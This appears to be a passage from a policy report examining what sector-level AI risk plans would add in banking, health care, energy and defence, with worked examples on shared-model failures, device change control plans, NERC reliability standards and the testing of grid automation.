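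The most advanced models also endanger banks that don't use them, so a plan covering only the AI that banks deploy would miss attacks from outside. Mills warns that AI lets attackers exploit existing weaknesses much faster, and cites a G7 cyber group's view that an attack on one widely used AI provider could affect many financial institutions. The bankers' plan mentions "critical coordination gaps" over frontier models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and suggests a government taskforce to map dependencies and rehearse for failures that affect several industries at once.

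Singapore divides the work between regulator and industry more clearly. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises the country's banks, writes guidelines on managing AI risk, and an industry handbook accompanies them. KPMG lists those guidelines among the sources for the American framework. The guidelines are not law, but the authority can consider how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk. A bank in Singapore therefore has more reason to use the handbook than an American bank has to use the Treasury framework. The regulator also decides what counts as adequate, while people who run the systems supply the detail.

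### An AI agent that pays invoices

Suppose ten banks each offer small businesses an AI agent that reads and pays invoices. Each bank's agent makes 100,000 payments a month and misreads the account number on one invoice in 10,000, so it sends ten payments a month to the wrong account.

A bank can deal with most of these errors by itself. A misread account number will nearly always look like a new payee, so the bank could have an employee check every first payment to an account. If 5% of payments go to new payees and each check takes two minutes, the work takes about 167 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. The bank could also cap the size of payments, let customers withdraw the agent's authority at any time, and keep a record of every action. In Mills's terms, a person acts as approver for the riskier payments and as observer for the rest. Existing rules give the bank and its managers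 good reason to take these steps.

Payments between institutions raise other problems. A customer might authorise an outside technology company's agent to pay from a bank account. If the agent pays a fraudster at another bank, the technology company and both banks could each deny responsibility. Mills points out that existing payment rules assume a human approves each payment. The bankers' plan proposes common standards for assigning liability, identifying agents and checking their authority. A sector plan is useful here because one bank can't write these standards alone, since the agent and the other bank would have to recognise them too.

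Shared models are harder to deal with. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each month of developing a serious fault, perhaps after an update, and a faulty model misdirects 5,000 payments at each bank using it. The table compares ten banks using ten separate models, whose faults are unrelated, with ten banks sharing one model.

| In a given month | Ten separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
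| Average misdirected payments, all banks | 500 | 500 |
| Chance that at least one bank has the fault | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten have it together | Almost zero | 1% |
| Misdirected payments if all ten have it | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Each bank would calculate the same risk in both cases, an average of 50 misdirected payments a month, so even an honestly completed risk register wouldn't distinguish between them. But customers are much worse off when all the banks have the fault together. If only one bank has it, businesses can pay urgent bills through another, and the affected bank can borrow staff to recover the money. If all ten have it, 50,000 payments go astray at once and every bank needs the same help.

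Banks may still have good reasons to share a model. A shared model twice as reliable as the separate ones would halve the average number of wrong payments, and its supplier could correct a fault once for every bank. Banks could keep those benefits and reduce the danger by installing updates at different times. One bank might run a new version for two weeks before the other nine adopt it, so an obvious fault would affect 10% of the payments. But no bank would want to go first every time, and the supplier might refuse to maintain two versions for a single customer. An agreement among all ten could settle the order and give them more bargaining power with the supplier.

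The supplier might also fail completely. Resilience rules would push each bank to arrange a backup, but all ten might choose the same second supplier. Each backup plan could pass a test on its own, but the second supplier could still collapse if all ten banks switched to it at once. A reviewer could notice this only by comparing the banks' plans. Mills warns that regulators may have a limited view of how much firms depend on the same models and infrastructure.

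British law offers a partial remedy by letting the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Supervisors then oversee the supplier's services to finance. In July 2026 the bankers' plan described important AI and cloud companies as still outside direct oversight and called for faster action. Designation would put a duty on the supplier that no group of banks could impose, but banks would still need a way to pay bills while the supplier was out of action.

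Agents can also cause trouble when they all work correctly but act alike. If millions of customers had agents that moved savings to whichever bank paid the most interest, a small change in rates could quickly shift large sums from one bank to another. Mills raises continuous movement of this kind as a theoretical possibility. The run on Silicon Valley Bank happened without such agents, so the possibility that they could speed up withdrawals is worth taking seriously. A bank can prepare by holding more cash, but it can't know how rival banks' customers have instructed their agents. Only a joint test could show how the agents behave together, which is a good argument for the stress tests that MPs requested.

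A mandated plan for finance could be fairly short. Banks could draft rules for staggering updates, agree who is liable for payments made by AI agents, and report which models and backups they use for each important service. The Bank of England and the FCA could compare the reports, run joint tests and reject arrangements that left too many banks dependent on one supplier. Incident reporting would probably have to be compulsory, because under a voluntary scheme a bank can learn from its competitors' incidents without reporting its own. If the industry produced no acceptable plan by the deadline, a fallback rule could require every bank to show that it can make essential payments for two days without its main AI supplier.

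## What would a sector plan add in health care?

In health care, scrutiny of an AI tool depends mainly on whether it legally counts as a medical device, whereas a bank's supervisors can ask about any AI system the bank uses. A company needs a regulator's permission to sell software that looks for strokes on brain scans, but usually not to sell software that writes up consultations, books appointments or helps insurers judge claims. A sector plan would add most for these less regulated tools, and for the period after a hospital has installed any tool.

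### Where device regulation stops

In the United States, the FDA considers software a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress exempted most administrative software, along with some programs that give doctors recommendations and show the reasons for them. The table shows how these rules usually apply to four common uses of AI.

| Use of AI | FDA check before sale? | Other rules that apply |
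|---|---|---|
| Flagging a possible stroke on a scan | Yes | Manufacturers must report serious malfunctions |
| Writing up a consultation for a doctor to review | Usually not | Privacy law, and negligence claims if a patient comes to harm |
| Scheduling appointments | No | Privacy law |
| Helping an insurer decide whether to pay for a treatment | No | State insurance law, or federal law for many employers' plans |

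Similarly, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) recently confirmed that it doesn't regulate some tools that only transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The agency advised users to think carefully about how to deploy them safely. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) is examining such tools in hospitals, and its *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) warns that people don't yet fully understand the risks.

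Device regulation depends on what the maker says a tool is for. A model that summarizes patient records could therefore reach a ward without any device regulator having examined it, if its maker describes it as a drafting aid. If the model left out an allergy, the omission could kill the patient, just as a missed stroke could, and the main safeguard would be the doctor's review.

KLRD's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), a briefing for Kansas legislators, describes a survey of 93 insurers in which 84% used AI or machine learning. Among those selling individual major medical insurance, 68% used it or were exploring it for prior authorisation, the approval a patient needs before the insurer will pay for a treatment. Some states are writing rules for this use of AI, but federal law usually shields employers' self-insured plans from state insurance laws, according to Becker's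 Payer Issues' *Federal vs. state AI rules*. Those plans must still give claims a "full and fair" review. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has also proposed a federal policy that would override many state AI laws.

The FDA's permission to sell an AI device is useful, but it proves less than patients might assume. Most manufacturers only have to show that a device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. MIT researchers could link only 34 of the AI devices on the market by December 2025, or 2.5%, to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Only three devices had studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

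### How a predetermined change control plan works

A manufacturer may want to retrain an AI device every few months, and a full FDA review of each significant change would be slow. Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers write a predetermined change control plan instead. The steps below follow FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) and Brown and Szewczyk's legal summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

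1. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it expects to make, such as retraining the model on images from newer scanners.
2. It writes a protocol for developing and testing those changes, including the results a new version must achieve before release.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes.
4. It submits the plan with its application to sell the device. The FDA reviews them together and can refuse to authorise the plan.
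5. Once the device is on sale, the manufacturer can release a listed change that passes the agreed tests, without applying again.
6. For a significant change outside the plan, the manufacturer must make a new submission.

Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, went through such an update. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out in people who didn't have it. No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test sets. The developers also had to check that the new version did no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients.

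According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a plan gives a manufacturer no general permission to put the device to new uses, let the model keep learning by itself, or replace the model. A company that wanted to swap one general-purpose model for another could easily have to go back to the FDA.

These plans do better on the four tests than nearly all the sector AI documents described earlier. The FDA can reject a plan, and a manufacturer that breaks one may be selling an unauthorised device, which can lead to a recall or court action. The commitments are specific, and a named company is responsible for them. The plans are weakest at rating risks, because the assessment covers the planned changes but leaves out much of what can go wrong on a ward, such as a tired doctor trusting the device too much.

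The fallback rule is already in force in health care. Without a plan, a manufacturer needs a new submission for every significant change, so p is 1 in the earlier bargaining model, and the FDA can insist on proper tests. But a plan also partly loosens the rules, because the FDA gives up its review of each new version in exchange for tests it approved in advance. Patients gain if faults get fixed sooner, but lose if the tests miss something a new review would have caught.

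Few manufacturers have taken up the offer. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) studied 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025 and found plans for only 43 of them, or 5.4%. The researchers called this a possible "missed opportunity" and couldn't identify what was holding manufacturers back, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Some companies may not retrain their models, or may make only changes too small to need a submission. Use is growing in radiology, where 22 of the 34 AI devices with plans received clearance in 2025, according to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of data up to April 2026.

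Hospitals can't see enough of the plans. Dabek and colleagues found that the public information for 72% of the plans included all four recommended elements: the list of changes, the protocol, the assessment of the changes' impact and a plan for notifying users. In the radiology review, no public summary described continuous monitoring of the device or how far its performance could fall before the manufacturer had to retrain it. The full plans may contain these details, since manufacturers give the FDA more than they publish, but hospitals need them when deciding how often to run their own tests.

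A sector plan could extend the idea to tools that the FDA doesn't check. The supplier of a note-taking tool could list its expected changes, test every new version on the same few thousand records, and send hospitals the results before release. A large hospital chain might get this by negotiating, but a rural hospital probably couldn't unless the whole industry used a standard contract that required it. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for changes defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

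### What the coalition asks of hospitals

Manufacturers write change control plans, and the nearest American equivalent for hospitals is guidance that the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published in September 2025. The Joint Commission is the main accreditor of American hospitals, many of which rely on its accreditation to qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. CHAI is a non-profit founded by clinicians. The California Hospital Association's *Guidance on Responsible Use of AI in Health Care Now Available* describes it as an alliance of health systems and technology companies. Its early members included the Mayo Clinic, Google and Microsoft.

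Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* covers seven areas: governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, incident reporting, bias, and training. It applies to administrative tools as well as medical devices, which fills part of the gap the FDA leaves. It recommends that hospitals ask suppliers how they tested a tool and whether they will test it on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. It also recommends that, after installation, hospitals check tools that influence clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork.

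This is sensible advice, but it sets no maximum error rate, sample size or testing interval. Many of the recommendations apply only "when possible" or "as appropriate". The advice also sorts tools in a way that could miss the allergy problem, because a hospital could easily class a summary tool as documentation and check it only occasionally.

Accreditation doesn't make any of this compulsory. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, describes the guidance as non-binding. In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a certification programme based on the same work, but that is also voluntary. Hooper Lundy, a law firm, points out that the programme doesn't evaluate individual AI products. An assessor checks whether the hospital has the right committees, safeguards and training. Outside certification of the chemical industry's Responsible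 Care programme had the same limit, and researchers found no clear effect on emissions or accidents.

In August 2026, Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey became the first health system to earn the certificate. It had already been refining its AI governance for years, according to *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* (Hughes, 2026). Early certificates may therefore reward hospitals for what they were already doing. The Joint Commission could change this by making some of the requirements a condition of accreditation. Rejection would then have real consequences, since losing accreditation can threaten a hospital's income.

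Critics have accused CHAI of serving its largest members. In 2025 officials in the Trump administration, including Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, likened it to a cartel that could shut out start-ups. CHAI's guidance describes three years of work with start-ups and patient groups as well as large companies, which answers part of this charge. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, has said that hospitals should be able to use the guidance whatever their resources (HIT Consultant, 2025).

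The text contains evidence for both sides. It lets small hospitals use their existing safety committees, and it is too lenient to keep many competitors out. But it also recommends CHAI's own form for describing AI models and mentions its forthcoming registry. If hospitals start requiring such documents, a large supplier will find them much easier to produce than a company with ten employees.

The section on incidents shows more clearly what the drafters wanted. It recommends that hospitals report AI-related harm and near misses confidentially to an independent body, and it lists avoiding "a new regulatory burden" as one advantage of keeping this voluntary. Hospitals can send reports to the patient safety organisation ECRI, which opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*), but a hospital that fears lawsuits still has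 good reason not to.

### What governments are doing

The US health department is mainly trying to increase the use of AI. In September, Landi (2026) reported in *At CTA event, federal health officials outline AI ambitions* that clinical AI had become a top priority for the agency that runs Medicare, but questions about evidence, safety and human oversight remain open. In August, the FDA published a discussion paper on the "unique risks" and possible benefits of generative AI in patient care, according to Reuter (2026) in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*.

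When the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) invited comments on AI, industry respondents asked it to coordinate its agencies, support hospitals' governance and help them evaluate tools, according to *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026). *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) describes the more basic problem that nobody in the United States clearly has the job of setting the rules, validating the models or paying for the harm. A sector plan could assign the first two jobs, but liability would probably need legislation.

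In September 2025, Britain's MHRA set up an independent commission led by NHS doctors. Its members included experts from Google and Microsoft, and one of its aims was to speed up access to AI note-taking, according to Digital Health's *Commission launched to help accelerate NHS use of AI* (2025). The commission still paid far more attention to safety than the government's life sciences adoption plan had. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that existing regulation was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such calls tend to have strong views or something to gain.

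The commission's recommendations appeared on 10 September 2026. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), new models would start under close supervision and get fuller authorisation only after performing well with real patients. Manufacturers would monitor devices throughout their working lives, and the public could look up safety problems. The commission also wants fines for manufacturers that break the law and a way to authorise changes in advance, similar to the American one.

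It found that many AI products enter the market in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers classify their own products, and thought that some of them needed more oversight. The trade body techUK had warned against classifying too much AI as medical devices. Both concerns are reasonable, because a full device review of every scheduling tool would waste the regulator's time, while a tool whose summaries affect prescriptions probably needs one.

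The commission proposed a toolkit for judging whether a hospital is ready to use a product, and contracts that divide responsibility between the supplier and the hospital. But the recommendations are not binding until the government acts, and it has not yet responded. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, which supplied research to the commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

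### Who tests the tools once they are installed

American hospitals' own testing of predictive models has been patchy. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey and found that 65% of hospitals used such models, for example to identify patients likely to deteriorate. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data, and only 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with high profit margins and those belonging to larger systems were more likely to run these tests.

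Figures for 2024 look better. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, the federal health technology office reported that about four in five hospitals using predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy and about three-quarters for bias. The two analyses may have counted differently, so the improvement could be smaller than it appears. The figures are also self-reported, and a hospital that tested only one model once could truthfully report that it tests. Neither set of figures covers how well hospitals check AI-written notes.

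A small hospital would struggle to find an AI tool's rare errors on its own, and extra staff would only partly solve this problem. Suppose a tool that summarizes patient records leaves an allergy out of one summary in 1,000. A pharmacist who compares 100 summaries with the original records has about a 10% chance of finding even one omission. If 50 hospitals using the same tool each check 100 summaries and pool the results, they should find about five omissions among the 5,000 summaries, and their chance of finding at least one is over 99%.

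The pooled figure could hide a fault at a single hospital, such as an old record system that doesn't pass allergies to the AI tool correctly. But if the tool omitted allergies from 5% of summaries there, the hospital's own 100 checks would almost certainly reveal the problem. At three minutes a summary, those checks would take five hours.

A sector plan could therefore require each small hospital to check 100 summaries when it installs a tool and again after each major update, and to send the results to a shared testing centre. Suppliers would have to pay for the centre and give notice of updates. In the United States, the Medicare agency could make taking part a condition of payment, and the NHS could write it into contracts. Under the fallback rule, a hospital that didn't take part could still use the tool, but a pharmacist would have to check every patient's allergies against the original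 record.

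## What would a sector plan add in energy?

The scrutiny an AI tool receives in energy should depend mainly on how long people have to catch a mistake, whereas in health care it depends on the tool's legal category. North American electricity companies already write their own reliability rules and can be fined for breaking them, which makes the industry a good test of a binding sector plan. But the industry took 12 years to bring in a rule on preparing power stations for winter, and its work on AI in control rooms has so far produced only advice. British guidance on AI in energy is detailed but optional.

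### Advice and automatic control

According to *Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Sectoral Transformation* (Buenaventura, Shenk and colleagues, 2025), most AI in energy is still fairly limited, though some applications are early attempts at sustained operation without people. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a paper by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes systems that forecast demand and recommend actions to control-room staff. The time available to correct an error varies greatly between uses.

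| Use of AI | Possible error | Rough time to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Advising when to replace a transformer | It misses signs of wear | Days or weeks |
| Forecasting tomorrow's demand | The forecast is too low | Hours |
| Recommending a switching operation | It would overload another line | Minutes |
| Controlling batteries automatically | Many stop supplying power together | Seconds |

Operators can compare an AI forecast with other evidence. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), guidance from the British energy regulator, suggests using AI alongside existing forecasting methods. If an AI model predicts demand of 40,000 megawatts (MW) tomorrow evening and an older method predicts 43,000 MW, the operator can arrange extra generation while looking for the reason for the difference.

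This check is weaker when both methods have learned from ordinary weather. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) reports that demand reached 69,000 MW in the Texas storm of February 2021. A typical winter peak was 57,000 MW, and the figure for an extreme winter was 67,000 MW.

Automatic control leaves much less room for human judgement. Ofgem warns that a badly implemented system could shut down equipment unnecessarily and cause failures to cascade through the grid. Suppose a grid has enough reserve to survive the sudden loss of 1,800 MW, and one company's software controls 50 batteries, each supplying 50 MW. If a faulty update stops them all at once, the grid loses 2,500 MW. Each battery's owner could truthfully say that losing 50 MW would be harmless. A sector plan could add a limit that no owner would think to set, such as updating no more than 36 of these batteries at a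 time, which would keep the loss within 1,800 MW.

### How electricity companies write binding rules

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) began as a voluntary industry body. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Alarm software at an Ohio utility had failed without its operators noticing, and investigators found that companies had broken several of NERC's voluntary rules. Congress passed a law in 2005 to make reliability standards enforceable, and the first became mandatory in 2007.

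Under NERC's usual procedure, a standard goes through four steps.

1. Someone proposes a standard, and a team made up mostly of industry experts drafts it.
2. NERC invites comments and holds a ballot. The voters belong to ten groups, including generators, transmission owners, large customers and government bodies. At least three-quarters of the ballot pool must take part, and two-thirds of the weighted vote must be in favour.
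3. NERC's board, whose members are independent of the industry, adopts the standard.
4. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves it for the United States or sends it back.

FERC can also order NERC to produce a standard on a particular problem, but it can't write one itself, and by law it must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. This leaves the drafting to engineers who know the equipment, but gives FERC less power than Australia's online safety regulator, which can replace a bad industry code with its own text. If voters reject a standard that FERC has ordered, NERC's board can bypass them through a special procedure. It first did so in August 2024, for a rule on how wind, solar and battery plants should behave during grid disturbances.

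Regional bodies audit companies and propose penalties, which depend on how much risk a violation created and how far the company fell short of the standard. NERC reviews the penalties and files them with FERC, which can change them. The legal maximum is more than $1.5 million per violation per day, but actual penalties are usually far lower. In 2019 a utility that the press identified as Duke Energy agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations of security standards, or about $79,000 each. Companies correct most minor violations without paying a penalty.

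### Cold weather, from guidance to law

Power stations in Texas froze in 1989. The state's recommendations afterwards were voluntary, and many of the same problems returned in 2011.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2011 | Cold disables 210 generating units in Texas. The grid operator cuts off 4,000 MW of demand, affecting 3.2 million customers |
| August 2011 | A joint FERC and NERC inquiry recommends better winter preparation. NERC later issues voluntary guidance |
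| January 2018 | Cold disables generators across the south-central states and brings the grid close to forced power cuts |
| July 2019 | Another joint inquiry recommends mandatory standards, and NERC starts work on them |
| February 2021 | The Texas operator cuts off up to 20,000 MW. More than 4.5 million people lose power |
| August 2021 | FERC approves the first mandatory standards on cold weather |
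| April 2023 | Those standards take effect |
| October 2024 | A stricter standard takes effect, requiring generators to prepare for a specified temperature |

The joint inquiry into the 2021 blackout put deaths at 210 or more, while the Texas health department counted 246. For more than two days, Texas lacked an average of 34,000 MW of generation, about half of the winter's peak demand. The grid came within about five minutes of a much larger collapse that could have taken weeks to repair.

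Ways to protect power stations from ice, including insulation, heating cables and windbreaks, were well known before the blackout. Generators also had a strong financial reason to keep running, because the wholesale price reached $9,000 per megawatt-hour. A 100 MW plant that sold all its output at that price would have earned $21.6 million in a day. But owners had to pay for protection every year against a storm that might not come for a decade. The inquiry found that 81% of the outages caused by freezing happened at temperatures above the minimum at which the units were supposed to be able to run.

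The first mandatory standard required each generator to write a cold-weather plan, maintain its freeze protection and train its staff, but it didn't require the plant to work at any particular temperature. The version that took effect in October 2024 defines an extreme temperature for each site as the one that only 0.2% of winter hours since 2000 have fallen below. With some exceptions, owners must make their units able to run at that temperature or write a plan to correct them.

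FERC had to push repeatedly to narrow those exceptions. An early version let owners excuse themselves for technical, commercial or operational reasons that they defined. FERC approved it in February 2023 but ordered NERC to tighten it. FERC approved a revised version in June 2024, again with orders to make changes, and a third in September 2025. This shows the value of an outside reviewer, since an owner who thought insulation too expensive could otherwise have called the cost a constraint.

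More than 12 years passed between the 2011 outages and the first binding duty to prepare for cold. Eight years of voluntary guidance had not been enough, and in 2019, after the near miss and the inquiry's recommendation, NERC started work on a standard. Pressure from the regulator started the process, and the deaths in 2021 probably made the standard much harder for companies to resist.

Texas wrote its own rule faster than NERC did. The legislature ordered the rule in June 2021, and in October the state utility commission told generators to complete a first set of preparations by 1 December. That deadline was less than ten months after the blackout, while NERC's first standard took effect 26 months after it. The Texas commission had less technical work to do because it could draw on recommendations from 2011, and it also didn't need two-thirds approval in an industry ballot.

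Mandatory standards seem to have helped, although storms differ too much for a simple comparison. Grid operators got through severe cold in January 2024 without ordering power cuts, and later inquiries credited better preparation. But frozen equipment caused only some of the outages in 2021. Fuel shortages, mainly of natural gas, caused almost a third, and NERC has no authority over gas wells.

### AI in American control rooms

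NERC has published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations. According to the American Public Power Association's summary, the paper links interest in AI to a rush of new products and the growing complexity of the power system. The paper is not binding, so it is closer to the winter guidance of the 2010s than to a standard.

Some existing standards do apply. People who run the main transmission system must hold a NERC certificate, and their employers must record the software on important computer systems and authorise changes to it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a supplier can update a model and change how an AI tool behaves without altering anything in that record. A tool that included every fault in its reports on Monday could start leaving some out on Tuesday, and the utility might see no change to approve. Ampyx Cyber is a consultancy that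 advises utilities, but it describes a real weakness in a rule written for ordinary software.

The US Department of Energy, the sector risk management agency for energy, published a summary of AI risks in April 2024. It added compromised software suppliers to the three kinds of risk in the federal template. But none of the assessments in the GAO audit, including the department's, measured both likelihood and impact.

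FERC and NERC have acted much faster on the electricity that AI consumes. In July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data centre demand in Virginia disconnected from the grid almost at once after a fault on a power line. A sudden drop in demand can destabilise a grid, just as losing a power station can. In July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to file standards for data centres and other large computing sites, according to *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (Patel, 2026). The draft standards passed their final ballot by mid-October. They would apply to sites that use at least 50 MW and connect at 100 kilovolts or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026).

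NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November, about four months after the order (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). FERC still has to approve it. NERC had been studying large loads since 2024, so it had earlier work to build on. The vote may also have been easier because many of the voters were power companies, while much of the cost would fall on the owners of data centres. A rule on AI in control rooms would bind the power companies, so NERC may well need an order from FERC to write one.

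FERC wouldn't have to settle how far automation will go before requiring companies to test updates and report failures in the tools they already use. Experts disagree on that question. In October 2026, participants in the National Academies workshop *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the Electricity System* (2026) were asked to discuss whether it was realistic to expect AI agents to run the grid autonomously.

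### British guidance and a delayed strategy

Ofgem's 2024 statement on AI was thin, but the regulator has since published two editions of guidance. In the second, from May 2026, Ofgem recommends assessing the likelihood and consequences of failure, monitoring systems for changes in behaviour, and adding conventional safety controls around AI. It also accepts that AI systems can't be fully tested. Ofgem's later *AI Reg Lab* (2026) adds that companies should document how staff review and challenge an AI system's recommendations, with more scrutiny for large investments.

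The guidance describes good practice and sets no limits on errors. Ofgem considers its existing rules appropriate for AI, since energy companies must already treat customers fairly and run their networks properly. Ofgem can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for breaking its licence. But Energy UK (2025), the industry's trade body, understood the draft guidance to mean that ignoring it should not in itself lead to action. On that reading, a network company could skip the recommended tests and face a penalty only if it broke an existing rule, perhaps after customers had lost power.

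Ofgem has recognised that guidance on governance doesn't show whether a system works. In June it asked for evidence on AI assurance, meaning the tests, audits and monitoring that check whether a system performs as it should. Ofgem's *AI assurance* (2026) says companies appear to have no shared idea of how much evidence is enough, to have few ways to monitor AI in real time, and to struggle to fit it into existing safety systems.

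Ofgem planned to consult on guidance in early 2027 if the case was strong, but by November 2026 it was already seeking views on a proposal, *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*. The proposal is again for good practice guidance, so it would fill a technical gap without creating a new duty. Ofgem's *AI technical sandbox* confirms that the regulator will also go ahead with a pilot in which companies can test AI away from the live grid.

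The technology industry wants regulators such as Ofgem to keep this work. techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (2026) argues that they can govern AI better than the government's cyber resilience bill could. It also recommends that the government map where infrastructure companies use AI and who is responsible for it. This suggests that Britain still lacks such a map, which any sector plan would need first.

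Lucy Yu, the UK government's AI champion for clean energy, published her final review of AI in electricity networks on 8 September. When her interim plan appeared in June, the government promised in *AI Champions' Adoption Plans* (2026) to publish a wider strategy before the end of the year. But on the day the final review came out, the energy minister Martin McCluskey said that the government would publish the strategy "next year" (McCluskey, in *Minister McCluskey speech on AI for clean energy vision*).

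*AI deployment in electricity networks* (Yu, 2026), a review based on more than 40 expert interviews, four roundtables and over 80 survey responses, recommends clear governance as systems become more autonomous, faster deployment of proven tools, and a move to "AI-enabled, risk-based operation and planning". Risk-based operation generally means setting safety margins according to the probability of failure instead of keeping them fixed. This could save a lot of money, because fixed margins leave equipment underused for most of the year. But those margins also protect the grid when a forecast is wrong. If operators use AI forecasts to help set smaller margins, a mistaken forecast becomes more dangerous and they have less time to correct it.

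The UK government published a consultation paper, *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026), instead of a strategy, and invited evidence until 6 November. The paper presents assurance partly as a way to remove a barrier to adoption, as the other champions' plans did, but it gives much more space to what could go wrong. For example, an operator could be legally responsible for decisions that an AI system makes too fast to examine, or a single cloud provider's failure could stop both the grid operator and the main generators from using their systems.

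The paper suggests that companies could introduce autonomy in stages and keep the ability to return to simpler controls. It leaves open how to test many AI systems that affect one another, and asks the industry for answers.

### When a system may act alone

One stage the government suggests is shadow operation, in which an AI system proposes actions while people still make the decisions. A reviewer could then count the proposals that would have been dangerous. The number of instructions that Britain's grid operator issued to balance supply and demand rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to more than 200,000. Suppose an AI system proposes 200,000 instructions in shadow operation, and engineers check them all in a simulator and find none that would have endangered the grid.

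When a trial finds no failures, dividing three by the number of attempts gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. The limit here is about one dangerous instruction in 67,000, so the system could still give three in the next 200,000. A plan could therefore start by letting the system control only equipment whose failure the grid could easily absorb, and add other equipment only after further trials.

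The calculation also assumes that future conditions resemble those in the trial. A system tested through a mild winter might behave very differently with demand at 69,000 MW and a third of the power stations frozen. NERC's cold-weather standard sets a temperature for which each plant must prepare. A plan for AI could similarly require each company to state the range of demand, weather and equipment faults in which it has tested a system, and to switch to simpler controls outside that range.

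FERC could order NERC to write such a standard without waiting for an accident, and Ofgem could propose it as a licence condition. A fallback rule could restrict a system to giving advice until a reviewer had approved its range. Operators would also need regular practice at running the grid without the system, since they would most often have to take over in the worst conditions.

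## Who checks a sector plan in defence?

In defence, the same ministry buys the AI, deploys it, writes the plan for managing its risks and decides whether the plan is good enough. Electricity companies also draft their own reliability rules, but an outside regulator can send the rules back. The American and British defence ministries have both written detailed rules for AI, but nearly everyone who could stop a system under those rules works for the ministry or runs it. Much of the evidence is also secret.

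Civilian AI law often excludes defence. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company uses them. The legislators reasoned that national security is the responsibility of each member state, and that international law is a better framework for military force. If a supplier sells the same model to a hospital and an army, the Act can apply to the hospital's use but not to the army's.

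In defence, the American sector assessments of 2024 covered the companies that make weapons and military supplies, so they don't fill the gap. The Pentagon is the sector risk management agency for these companies. A plan for them might deal with hackers who use AI to steal missile designs from a small supplier. Larry Clinton of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group that is comparing AI risks in five sectors, describes failure among defence contractors as "a classification and national security problem". Even an excellent plan for contractors could leave out how the armed forces choose targets.

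### What the Pentagon promised

In June 2022 the Pentagon published its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*. It was meant to put into practice the principles that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Chief Digital and AI Office led the work and produced one of the promised items, a toolkit for checking projects against the principles, but project teams didn't have to use it.

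The Department of Defense Inspector General found that more basic work was late. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) reported that a directive setting out the AI office's powers, due by June 2022, was still a draft two years later. Officials blamed a shortage of staff and the number of offices they had to consult. Others in the department were unsure what the AI office was responsible for. The inspector general did not check every promise in the 2022 pathway, and nobody has published a full account of which ones the Pentagon kept. GAO separately found that the department had not finished defining and identifying its AI workforce.

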